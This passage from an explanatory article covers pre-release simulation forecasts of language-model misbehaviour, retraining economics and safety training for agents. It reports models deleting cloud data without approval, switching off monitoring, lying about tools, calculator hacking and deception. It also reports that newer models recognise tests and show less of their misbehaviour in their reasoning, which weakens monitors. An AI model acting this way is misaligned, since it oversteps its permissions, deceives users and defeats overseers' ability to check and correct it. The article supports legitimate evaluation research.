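A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran it again on its own users' conversations. This gives r(5.4→5.4), which lets them split the forecast error into two factors:

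r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in where the conversations came from, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies by the same model in the same deployment, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

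The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, changed conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5, leaving a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web searches are also hard to reproduce because the results change over time.

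Changes in conversations probably contributed less to the error because each model replaced a similar one in the same product within a few months. Using more recent conversations might reduce this part of the error further. Most misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

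OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour before release by running it on GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company then changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI did rerun GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.5's own users. The median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour, and several errors in the second group were too large to be noise.

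### Agents that use tools

The environment matters even more for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. One task can involve hundreds of these steps, and the result of each depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would make the simulation realistic, but the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

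Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using conversations with GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5. The second model could see the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, look up the results of similar commands, and read from online services but not change them.

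To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to judge which was real. The judge picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned both the simulation and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may somewhat overstate the realism. For later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported rates of about 42% and 43%.

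The GPT-5.6 simulation indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. When OpenAI's staff began to use the model, internal monitoring found an increase of similar size. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate in OpenAI's chart at about one in 400 tasks.

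Such absolute rates call for caution. When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.6 Sol again, with different tasks and a revised list of categories, the monitor flagged actions of this severity in 73 of 54,218 tasks, or about one in 740. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable, because the environment and grader are the same for both. On those 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 such flags, 53% fewer than its predecessor.

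Even this comparison has weaknesses. The monitor relies heavily on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. The improvement remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, but this check can only exclude cases where the awareness appeared in the model's written output.

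Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests for deception and sabotage on GPT-6 Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In November 2026, OpenAI reported even more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A simulation realistic enough for GPT-5.2 may not be realistic enough for its successors.

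### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats.

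Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but less useful for choosing between two similar models. In the main study, which used three of the models, forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

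Old conversations can still reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, although those conversations date from well before the model existed. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

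Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these categories about 37 times those in the others. This ratio is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The estimates for these six could still plausibly have been worse, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents.

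Researchers can also use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety audits, the rankings from the two methods were nearly identical. GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could share this bias.

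### Using an estimate in a release decision

OpenAI used the method when deciding on the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. To reduce the effect of the artificial environment, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the overall risk.

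For such a decision, a forecast in cases per 100,000 replies is more useful than a score on hard prompts, because a developer can multiply it by the expected number of replies and the harm per case. The developer should still allow for large errors, because the calculator-hacking forecast was 17 cases per million replies and the real rate was 352. OpenAI also tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one category in ten could have looked different by chance even if nothing had changed.

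The method cannot measure rare but severe failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke severe failures, and monitoring after release.

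The method also depends on past conversations resembling future ones. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that it would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do. If a new version can make payments for the first time, no old conversation will contain a request to pay someone, so a larger sample will not help. This is the same lack of overlap that makes it impossible to split a performance gap by cause.

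The same limit applies to a model that moves to a new site. In the invented example, running the model on past cases from its old sites would have given an error rate of about 8% again. Running it on 400 past cases from the new site before launch would probably have revealed the gap, provided the staff there had already decided those cases themselves and knew the correct answers.

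## When retraining on deployment data is worth it

Retraining makes sense when the performance gap is real and harmful, the new conditions will last, the inputs contain the information the model needs, and the operator can get correct labels for the new data. A random sample of labelled cases can show whether the gap is real. A shift in the inputs alone is not enough evidence of a gap. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 transactions in which 190 of 428 input variables had clearly shifted, but a fraud model did not consistently perform worse on the later transactions.

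Whether the new conditions will last is often a guess. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats the decision as a choice between two risks. An operator pays for retraining whether or not the world has really changed, but keeping the old model is expensive only if it has. The operator should therefore retrain when

probability of a lasting shift > cost of retraining / cost of keeping the old model if the shift lasts

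The paper recommends assuming a higher probability around known events, such as a product launch or price change, and demanding stronger evidence in quiet periods.

More data cannot make up for a missing input. In the employment example, new data from Maryland could have corrected the model's average predictions there, but the model still could not have distinguished people by education. A quick way to check whether retraining would help is to train a trial model on some of the labelled deployment cases and test it on the rest. With a few hundred cases, this test can detect only a large improvement.

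The time it takes to get correct labels varies widely. A hospital soon knows whether it has admitted a patient, but training a model to predict suicide attempts over the coming year requires a year of follow-up for each patient, so even the newest complete training cases are a year old.

### Costs and break-even

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of errors to the cost of retraining and look for the schedule with the lowest total. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. Then

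total cost = eN · (α · number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

α = c / (eN)

The error rate in each period is that of the most recently trained model. α is the ratio of the cost of one retraining to the cost of getting every case wrong for one period.

In the invented example, a week in which the model was always wrong would cost 1,000 × $40 = $40,000, so α is $60,000 / $40,000 = 1.5. Retraining lowers the error rate by 0.05, from 14% to 9%, so it pays for itself after 1.5 / 0.05 = 30 weeks of use. The new model avoids 50 errors a week, which saves $2,000 a week and covers the $60,000 cost of retraining in 30 weeks.

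Regol and colleagues assume that a retrained model is available in the same period as the decision to retrain. In the example, retraining takes 12 weeks, so the site breaks even 42 weeks after deciding to retrain. The next table shows how the value of retraining depends on how long the site keeps the system under the new conditions.

| Weeks from decision to end of use | Weeks with new model | Errors avoided | Saving | Saving minus cost |
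|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14 | 700 | $28,000 | −$32,000 |
| 42 | 30 | 1,500 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 52 | 40 | 2,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 104 | 92 | 4,600 | $184,000 | $124,000 |

The table assumes that the shift lasts. If conditions returned to normal before the new model was ready, retraining would save nothing. For an operator who plans to use the system for one more year, retraining is therefore worth it only if the probability of a lasting shift is above 75% ($60,000 / $80,000). For two more years of use, the threshold falls to 33%. Both thresholds would be higher if the retrained model did worse than the old one once conditions returned to normal.

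The 720 extra errors during the 12-week wait do not affect this comparison, because they occur whether or not the site retrains. They matter for the choice of interim measures.

The payback time depends on the expected gain, which the operator can only estimate in advance. If the new model had an error rate of 11% instead of 9%, it would need 50 weeks of use to pay for itself. The operator should also compare retraining with the best cheaper alternative, which may not be the current model as it stands. If adjusting the outputs could lower the error rate to 11%, retraining would gain only another 2 points and would take 75 weeks to pay for itself. The cost per error matters just as much. At $400 per error, retraining would pay for itself in three weeks.

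### Forecasting the benefit

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings the cheapest schedule can contain. Let T be the number of periods ahead. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between models trained in two consecutive periods, when both run on the same cases. Then

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

If the right-hand side is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. With α = 1.5 and L = 0.05, the square root is about 5.5, so the limit rules out retraining only for horizons shorter than about 6.5 weeks. But retraining takes 30 weeks of use to break even, even with no wait for the new model.

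The limit is so loose because it allows for the worst case, in which each week's model is 5 points better than the last. A model ten weeks newer could then be 50 points better, whereas the total improvement in the example is 5 points. The length of a period therefore matters. If we count in quarters of 13 weeks, α falls to about 0.115, and with the same L the limit rules out retraining for horizons of up to two quarters, which is close to the true answer.

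L is also hard to know in advance. In a test on synthetic data, Regol and colleagues set L to the largest difference they had observed. The limit then ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, but someone with perfect knowledge of the future would have stopped retraining at about 0.5.

The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) is a proposed method for deciding in practice when to retrain. The operator first collects the error rates of earlier models on data from later periods. A simple linear regression then predicts future error rates from when a model was trained, when it is used, the time between the two, and how far the average inputs have moved recently. To account for uncertainty in these predictions, the method calculates a range of total costs with and without retraining and recommends the option whose 95th percentile is lower. It repeats the forecast each period with the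 latest results.

The researchers tested UPF on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, with eight retraining decisions in each run. They compared it with CARA, a cost-aware method from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, and with drift detectors, which signal when recent data or errors differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The next table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. Cost is the sum of the eight error rates plus α for each retraining.

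| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, a drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

ADWIN retrained equally often whether retraining was cheap or expensive, because it ignores the cost of retraining. UPF came close to the ideal when retraining was expensive. When retraining was cheap, it had the lowest cost of the practical methods but retrained less than half as often as it should have. Small differences in such results mean little, since the costs of CARA and the schedule with perfect foresight differ by 0.10 with expensive retraining even though neither retrained at all.

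Averaged over a range of values for α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's lead over the next-best method was 18% for classifying wildlife photographs but under half a percent for two sets of online reviews. In the main tests, UPF learned from 21 past measurements of how models aged. An organisation with its first model at its first site has no such measurements, so it will have to rely on a break-even calculation.

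Operators rarely know α precisely, but on one of the review datasets, only large errors in α raised UPF's total cost by more than 1%. Overestimating α was worse than underestimating it.

### Which cases have become stale

An average error rate can be a poor guide to whether retraining is worthwhile if the labelled data differ from the cases users bring. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of a property firm whose model predicts house prices. If prices have changed for studio flats but the firm's customers ask only about mansions, retraining will hardly help them.

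CARA therefore estimates the cost of keeping a stale model from errors near the users' cases. For a new case q,

staleness of q = average over labelled cases of [similarity to q × model's error on the labelled case]

CARA decides whether to retrain by comparing the model's errors on recent labelled data with its errors on the training data. For each new case, it weights these errors by how similar the cases they occurred on are to the new one. It adds up the weighted errors for all new cases, separately for each dataset, and the difference between the two sums is the relative staleness cost. If users have merely started to bring harder cases, both sums rise together, the difference stays near zero, and CARA does not retrain. This avoids some useless retraining, but it can also miss a chance to improve the model, because refitting on reweighted old data sometimes helps, as it did in one of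 Cai and colleagues' employment experiments.

CARA measures the cost of retraining in errors, so the $60,000 in the invented example becomes 1,500 errors. The method also assumes that a newly retrained model has no staleness. With perfect estimates, it would therefore count the whole 6-point gap as recoverable and put the break-even point at 25 weeks instead of 30. Regol and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, saying that CARA's objective assumes the task has not become harder. The comparison with the model's own training data could exaggerate the benefit further, because models usually make fewer errors on data they were trained on.

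Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tried three versions of CARA. The first retrains when the current staleness exceeds a threshold, the second retrains when the total staleness since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, and the third retrains at fixed intervals. Each version sets its threshold or interval by replaying past data. The table shows how much the average cost of several rules exceeded that of the best possible schedule on three real datasets.

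| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, fixed intervals | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Retrain if current staleness exceeds the retraining cost | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM, another drift detector | 157% | 100% | 57% |

On electricity prices, never retraining had a far lower cost than following either drift detector. The simple rule in the third row did almost as well as CARA's threshold version, so most of the benefit seems to come from considering costs at all. On forest cover, the threshold version averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 80% for ADWIN, which retrained more than twice as often, so the savings did not come from better predictions. The costs also depend on CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of a count of actual errors, which favours CARA.

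### How often to retrain

Dasari's experiments were more favourable to fixed schedules. They limited each policy to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and included the delay before a new model comes into use. When the relation between inputs and answers changed once, suddenly or gradually, retraining at regular intervals beat both ADWIN and a trigger based on the error rate. Its accuracy was roughly 9 to 16 percentage points higher on synthetic data and up to 27 points higher on network-intrusion data. The error trigger used up many of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the change, and ADWIN often missed gradual changes. Triggers did better only when conditions kept switching between two states.

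These results are consistent with the high cost of fixed intervals on the electricity data, because Dasari compared accuracy under a fixed budget, where a policy gained nothing by leaving retrainings unused, while Mahadevan and Mathioudakis counted a cost for each retraining. A schedule is more attractive to an operator who has already paid for a retraining team than to one who pays $60,000 each time.

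Delay limits both approaches. In Dasari's simulations, each retraining took 12 weeks and a new one could not start until the last had finished, so the invented site could complete at most four a year.

Dasari also tested models that learned a little from every new case. For these models, no retraining policy made a practically important difference. But the experiments used simple linear models, and the models received each correct answer immediately, which is impossible when labels take a long time to arrive.

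*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows what regular retraining can achieve when it takes few resources. The researchers replayed 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital from mid-2018 to mid-2024. Their model used information recorded on arrival to estimate each child's probability of admission. Adding up a day's probabilities gives the expected number of beds needed. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and compared ten retraining frequencies over the next five years.

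| Retraining | Average error in daily beds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 0.831 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Longer intervals generally did worse, though retraining every two years happened to beat retraining every year on bed forecasts. When an update happens relative to a change probably matters, as well as the average interval. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly.

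The benefit looks much smaller on other measures. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none, where lower is better. Errors about individual children partly cancel out in a daily total, but a general underestimate does not. With 187 visits a day, underestimating each child's probability of admission by an average of 4 points leaves the hospital more than seven beds short. Whether retraining is worthwhile therefore depends on how staff use the predictions, and a hospital that only needed to rank children by risk would have gained little.

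One retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so even a small benefit could justify the computing time. The study did not include recalibration as a separate option, although much of the damage was to the predicted probabilities. It was also a simulation on past data, so nobody has yet shown that better forecasts would improve the use of beds.

### Whether to keep the old data

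Retraining on new deployment data can work better when older data is kept. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, compared several ways to combine old and new records when predicting suicide attempts among patients of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on other patients from the same year. Models trained only on that year's data had an average AUC of 0.763. Adding data from all earlier years raised the average to 0.800.

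Retraining only on the newest cases can produce a worse model, even when those cases match current conditions best. Suicide attempts are rare, and one year of records probably contains too few to estimate the effects of more than 100 variables reliably. Pooled models also scored higher than single-year models when the researchers tested them on patients at Duke University's hospitals, averaging 0.818 compared with 0.799.

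Pooling treats old and recent cases as equally informative. ADAPT, the researchers' own method, instead fits a separate model for each year and considers weighted mixtures of them, keeping only those that still work reasonably well on held-out recent cases. It then looks for the model with the best worst-case performance across these mixtures, on the assumption that the future will resemble some combination of the past and present. ADAPT reached an average AUC of 0.815 at Mass General Brigham and 0.846 at Duke.

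The researchers also measured aging, defined as the share of a model's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) that it lost over time. After eight years, the average loss was 7.7% for ADAPT, 12.1% for pooled models and more than 17% for single-year models. Slower aging makes each retraining more valuable, because the new model stays useful for longer. But ADAPT's assumption can fail, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

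Old data help less after a strong outcome shift. In the researchers' synthetic tests, models trained on old and current data together did worse than models trained only on current data once there were enough current cases. Developers can test both options on recent cases kept out of training.

### When predictions change the outcomes

The calculations so far assume that the model's predictions do not affect the correct answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several kinds of predictions that do, which researchers call performative. A bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments may then cause the default. Doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who is predicted to die. Readmission warnings can have the opposite effect, when the hospital's response prevents the readmission.

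Retraining on outcomes that the model's predictions have influenced can make a good model worse. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of returning to hospital if nobody intervenes. The hospital gives more help to patients with higher predicted risks, and this help lowers the actual risk by half a percentage point for each percentage point of predicted risk. The model at first predicts the untreated risk correctly, and the hospital then retrains it on the outcomes of each round.

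| Round | Predicted risk | Patients who return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | 26.7% |

In the first round, the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it correctly predicts what would happen without help. By the end, its predictions match the outcomes perfectly, but more patients return to hospital than at the start. An operator who looked only at the difference between predictions and outcomes would have counted this as a successful repair.

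Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses such loops in general. In the simplest case, let s be the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model and b the strength of the feedback. Retraining then gives

next prediction = s + b · current prediction

Here s is 40% and b is −0.5. Repeated retraining settles at s / (1 − b) if b lies between −1 and 1. If b were −1, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. If b were below −1, the formula would give ever larger swings.

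Regularisation, a penalty on large predictions during training, can make the process settle even when the feedback is strong. With a penalty of size δ, the rule becomes

next prediction = (s + b · current prediction) / (1 + δ)

This settles whenever |b| < 1 + δ. The penalty also changes the final predictions. In the hospital example, a penalty of 1 would lower the predicted risk to 16%. If b is the same for everyone, the model still ranks patients correctly by their untreated risk, which may be enough to decide who gets help first.

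If b varies, even the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, the patients in the example get a predicted risk of 26.7%. Patients who have an untreated risk of 30% but do not benefit from the help would keep a prediction of 30% and move ahead of them in the queue.

Hardt shows that an operator can estimate the strength of the feedback from two retrainings. In the example, the prediction first falls by 20 points and then rises by 10, and dividing the second change by the first gives b = −0.5. Substituting b into the formula recovers the untreated risk of 40%. This works only if s and b stay constant, so it is unreliable when conditions are changing for other reasons, which is usually why an operator is retraining. Where possible, taking no action on a small random share of predictions gives more direct evidence.

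Language models can form a similar loop when developers train them on text from earlier models. Hardt considers a model that learns its training distribution perfectly. If 90% of the training text in each round comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human text, the difference between the model's output and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of it remains. If developers instead keep all old text and add new text in the same 90/10 mix, the difference still vanishes in theory. But Hardt's formula implies that shrinking it to a tenth of its original size would take billions of rounds if the initial collection is about as large as each addition. Without fresh human text, the model's output never gets closer to human text.

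Even when retraining settles, it may settle on the wrong model. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse a model that predicts a single number. Imagine a garage that quotes every customer the same repair time. Suppose that raising the quote by one hour lengthens the average repair by μ hours and raises the standard deviation by σ hours. Retraining settles on a quote equal to the average repair time. It ignores the fact that a different quote would make repair times more predictable. Compared with the best possible quote, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of

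1 + σ² / (1 − μ)²

If μ and σ are both 0.5, the error is twice as large as it needs to be. If the quote affects only the average, σ is zero and retraining gives the best answer. Kabra and Patel show that a suitable penalty can correct the problem when σ is not zero, but calculating it requires good estimates of the feedback, which an operator may not have.

When samples are small, random error in one round changes the next model, which changes the next set of outcomes, so the model keeps fluctuating however often the operator retrains. With μ = 0.5, the model's variance is eventually a third larger than the variance from sampling error alone, and with μ = 0.9 it is about five times as large. Kabra and Patel prove that the fluctuations die out if the operator uses more data each round or applies a growing penalty for departing from the previous model. A growing penalty would also slow the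 model's response to the next real shift.

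## How retraining is carried out and why it takes long

In the invented example, retraining takes 12 weeks, but the site spends only one of them training the new model. It spends the other 11 getting data, checking the result and putting the model into use.

| Step | Weeks | What the team decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect cases | 1–4 | Which cases represent the new conditions | The sample misses a group or a season |
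| Wait for correct answers | 5–8 | When enough answers have arrived | The quickest answers give a distorted picture |
| Train | 9 | How much old data to keep, and whether to fine-tune or start afresh | The model loses abilities it had |
| Test and obtain approval | 10–11 | Whether the new model should replace the old one | A better average hides new errors |
| Release in stages | 12 | Whether to continue or go back to the old model | Some faults appear only in live use |

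If the new model takes 12 weeks to deploy and conditions change again 26 weeks after the decision to retrain, it will have been in use for only 14 weeks, less than half of the 30 needed to justify the retraining.

### Collecting cases and waiting for answers

In four weeks, the site collects 4,000 cases, about 800 of them from the subgroup with the 32% error rate. That is probably enough for a simple model. But a group that makes up 1% of cases would contribute only 40, and one month of data doesn't cover other seasons. Some situations are too rare to collect by waiting, so Waymo, the driverless taxi company, made special arrangements to collect data on school buses.

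If a team tries to save time by collecting only the cases that the old model got wrong, the new model will learn from a very unusual mix of cases. It could then do worse on the 86% that the old model handled correctly.

Each extra week of data collection also delays the new model, which would have avoided 50 errors that week. If the site plans to use the system for a year, another week of collection is worthwhile when it lowers the new model's error rate by at least about 0.13 percentage points, which is 50 errors spread over the remaining 39,000 cases. If the site plans to use the system for only 26 weeks, the extra data must lower the rate by nearly 0.4 points.

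The team next has to deal with the label delay. In the example, every correct answer arrives four weeks after the prediction, so the answers for cases from week 4 arrive in week 8. The team could start earlier with the answers it has, which at this site would only reduce the sample size. Elsewhere, when an answer arrives can depend on what it is. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans and 100 borrowers default, at an even rate over the year. After six months the lender knows of 50 defaults and no completed repayments. If it trains a model only on the settled loans, the model will learn that everybody defaults. If it counts the open loans as repaid, the default rate in the data will be half the true rate.

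Experts can shorten the wait for labels by supplying them when the answer is visible in the case itself, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. They can't do this for an outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a patient will return to hospital next month.

### How delay changes the best strategy

Most tests of retraining methods ignore these delays. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, measured the effect of such delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The bank typically waits 10 days to learn the correct answer, then 28 days for quality checks and manual validation before a new model goes live. Its security policy forbids letting the model learn directly from live data, which would bypass these checks.

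Let δ_l be the label delay and δ_d the deployment delay. A model trained on day t can learn only from cases that arrived by day t − δ_l, and it can make predictions only from day t + δ_d. Its newest training case is therefore at least

δ_l + δ_d

old when the model starts work. That is 38 days at the bank. At the invented site it is eight weeks, four for the answers and four for training, testing and release.

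The researchers replayed 1.09 million transactions from a 5.6-year period and compared fixed retraining intervals with drift detectors. Their model predicted whether the bank would accept or refuse a transaction. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and they built it following the bank's instructions because the deployed model was too sensitive to share. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

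Without delays, the best strategy used Page-Hinkley, a detector that looks for a lasting change in the average error, and scored 0.5909. With the bank's delays, the best strategy used HDDM-W, which gives more weight to recent errors, and scored 0.5871. The researchers estimate that a hundredth of a point corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the difference corresponds to roughly 1,100. The difference is also large compared with the total benefit of retraining. Ignoring the delays overstated by up to 40% how well retraining made up for the shift.

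Retraining triggered by the drift detector HDDM-W beat the best fixed schedule with 32 retrainings instead of 136. This matters at the bank because putting a model into production costs far more there than labelling data or computing. But with a budget of up to seven retrainings, fixed intervals worked best, which is consistent with Dasari's results for small budgets.

Simonetto and colleagues then halved or doubled the deployment delay without adjusting the detectors. Only three kinds of strategy stayed among the best in both cases: retraining at fixed intervals, HDDM-W, and a detector that compares the distribution of new inputs with that of old ones. A team that speeds up its approval process should therefore re-evaluate its rule for triggering retraining.

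Delay can make retraining useless. On a public dataset of electricity prices, when the total delay was 38 days, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model. With a 10-day delay, some detectors led to better results than the original model, but only with 12 or more retrainings. Regol and colleagues had found that retraining was worthwhile on the same kind of prediction when it was cheap, but they assumed that each new model was available immediately. The 38-day delay came from banking and may be unrealistic for electricity prices. Still, the result suggests comparing how long retraining takes with how long conditions usually stay stable before paying for data or computing.

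### Old data, new data and forgetting

Once the labels arrive, the team has to choose how much old data to include. Older records helped Xiong and colleagues predict suicide attempts. At the bank, an intermediate amount worked best. With realistic delays, models trained on the latest 400,000 transactions scored 0.5857 on average, compared with 0.5841 for all available data and 0.5723 for the latest 50,000. On a public dataset of loan applications, the latest 200,000 cases gave the best score, but using all the data did almost as well.

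The bank study also suggests that teams can save work by searching carefully for the best model settings once, at the start. Repeating the search at each retraining brought almost no further benefit.

The team must also choose between training from scratch and fine-tuning. A small model can train from scratch in minutes, as at the children's hospital in Perth. Training a large language model from scratch would be far too slow and expensive, so developers usually fine-tune it. But fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so each step can worsen its performance on tasks that the new examples do not cover, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

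Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data. They can also add a penalty for moving away from the old model:

training loss = error on new examples + λ · distance from the old model

If λ is zero, the old model is only a starting point. If λ is very large, the model forgets little but also learns little. The right value depends on the shift, because after a strong outcome shift some of the old behaviour is wrong and the model should lose it.

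Forgetting can affect safety as well as skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a language model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same parameters as its abilities, so updating the abilities could weaken the refusals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews several chatbot experiments in which further training weakened safety, sometimes even when the new data was harmless.

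### Safety training for agents

Plaut's own experiments, which tested agents, had a more encouraging result. Most of the requests were legitimate but could be carried out in a dangerous way. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but does not give the dose. One model picked a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user which dose to enter.

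The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the results of the agent's actions. Another language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The training method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of runs on the same task and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

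Some models had safety training first and helpfulness training second. To see how much of the safety gain survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 0 means the second round of training erased the safety gain from the first, and a value of 1 means it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gain survived on average. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05, and values above 1 are probably noise.

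The order of training mattered. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of its benefit remained after safety training, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. A developer who adds safety training last may therefore lose much of what earlier training achieved.

Plaut also found that models that became safer became less helpful, regardless of the order of training. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. This may be partly because the combined dataset was much smaller than the others.

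These results may not generalise, because they come from one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Each training configuration needed about 20 GPU-hours, but the full set of experiments took about 400 GPU-days.

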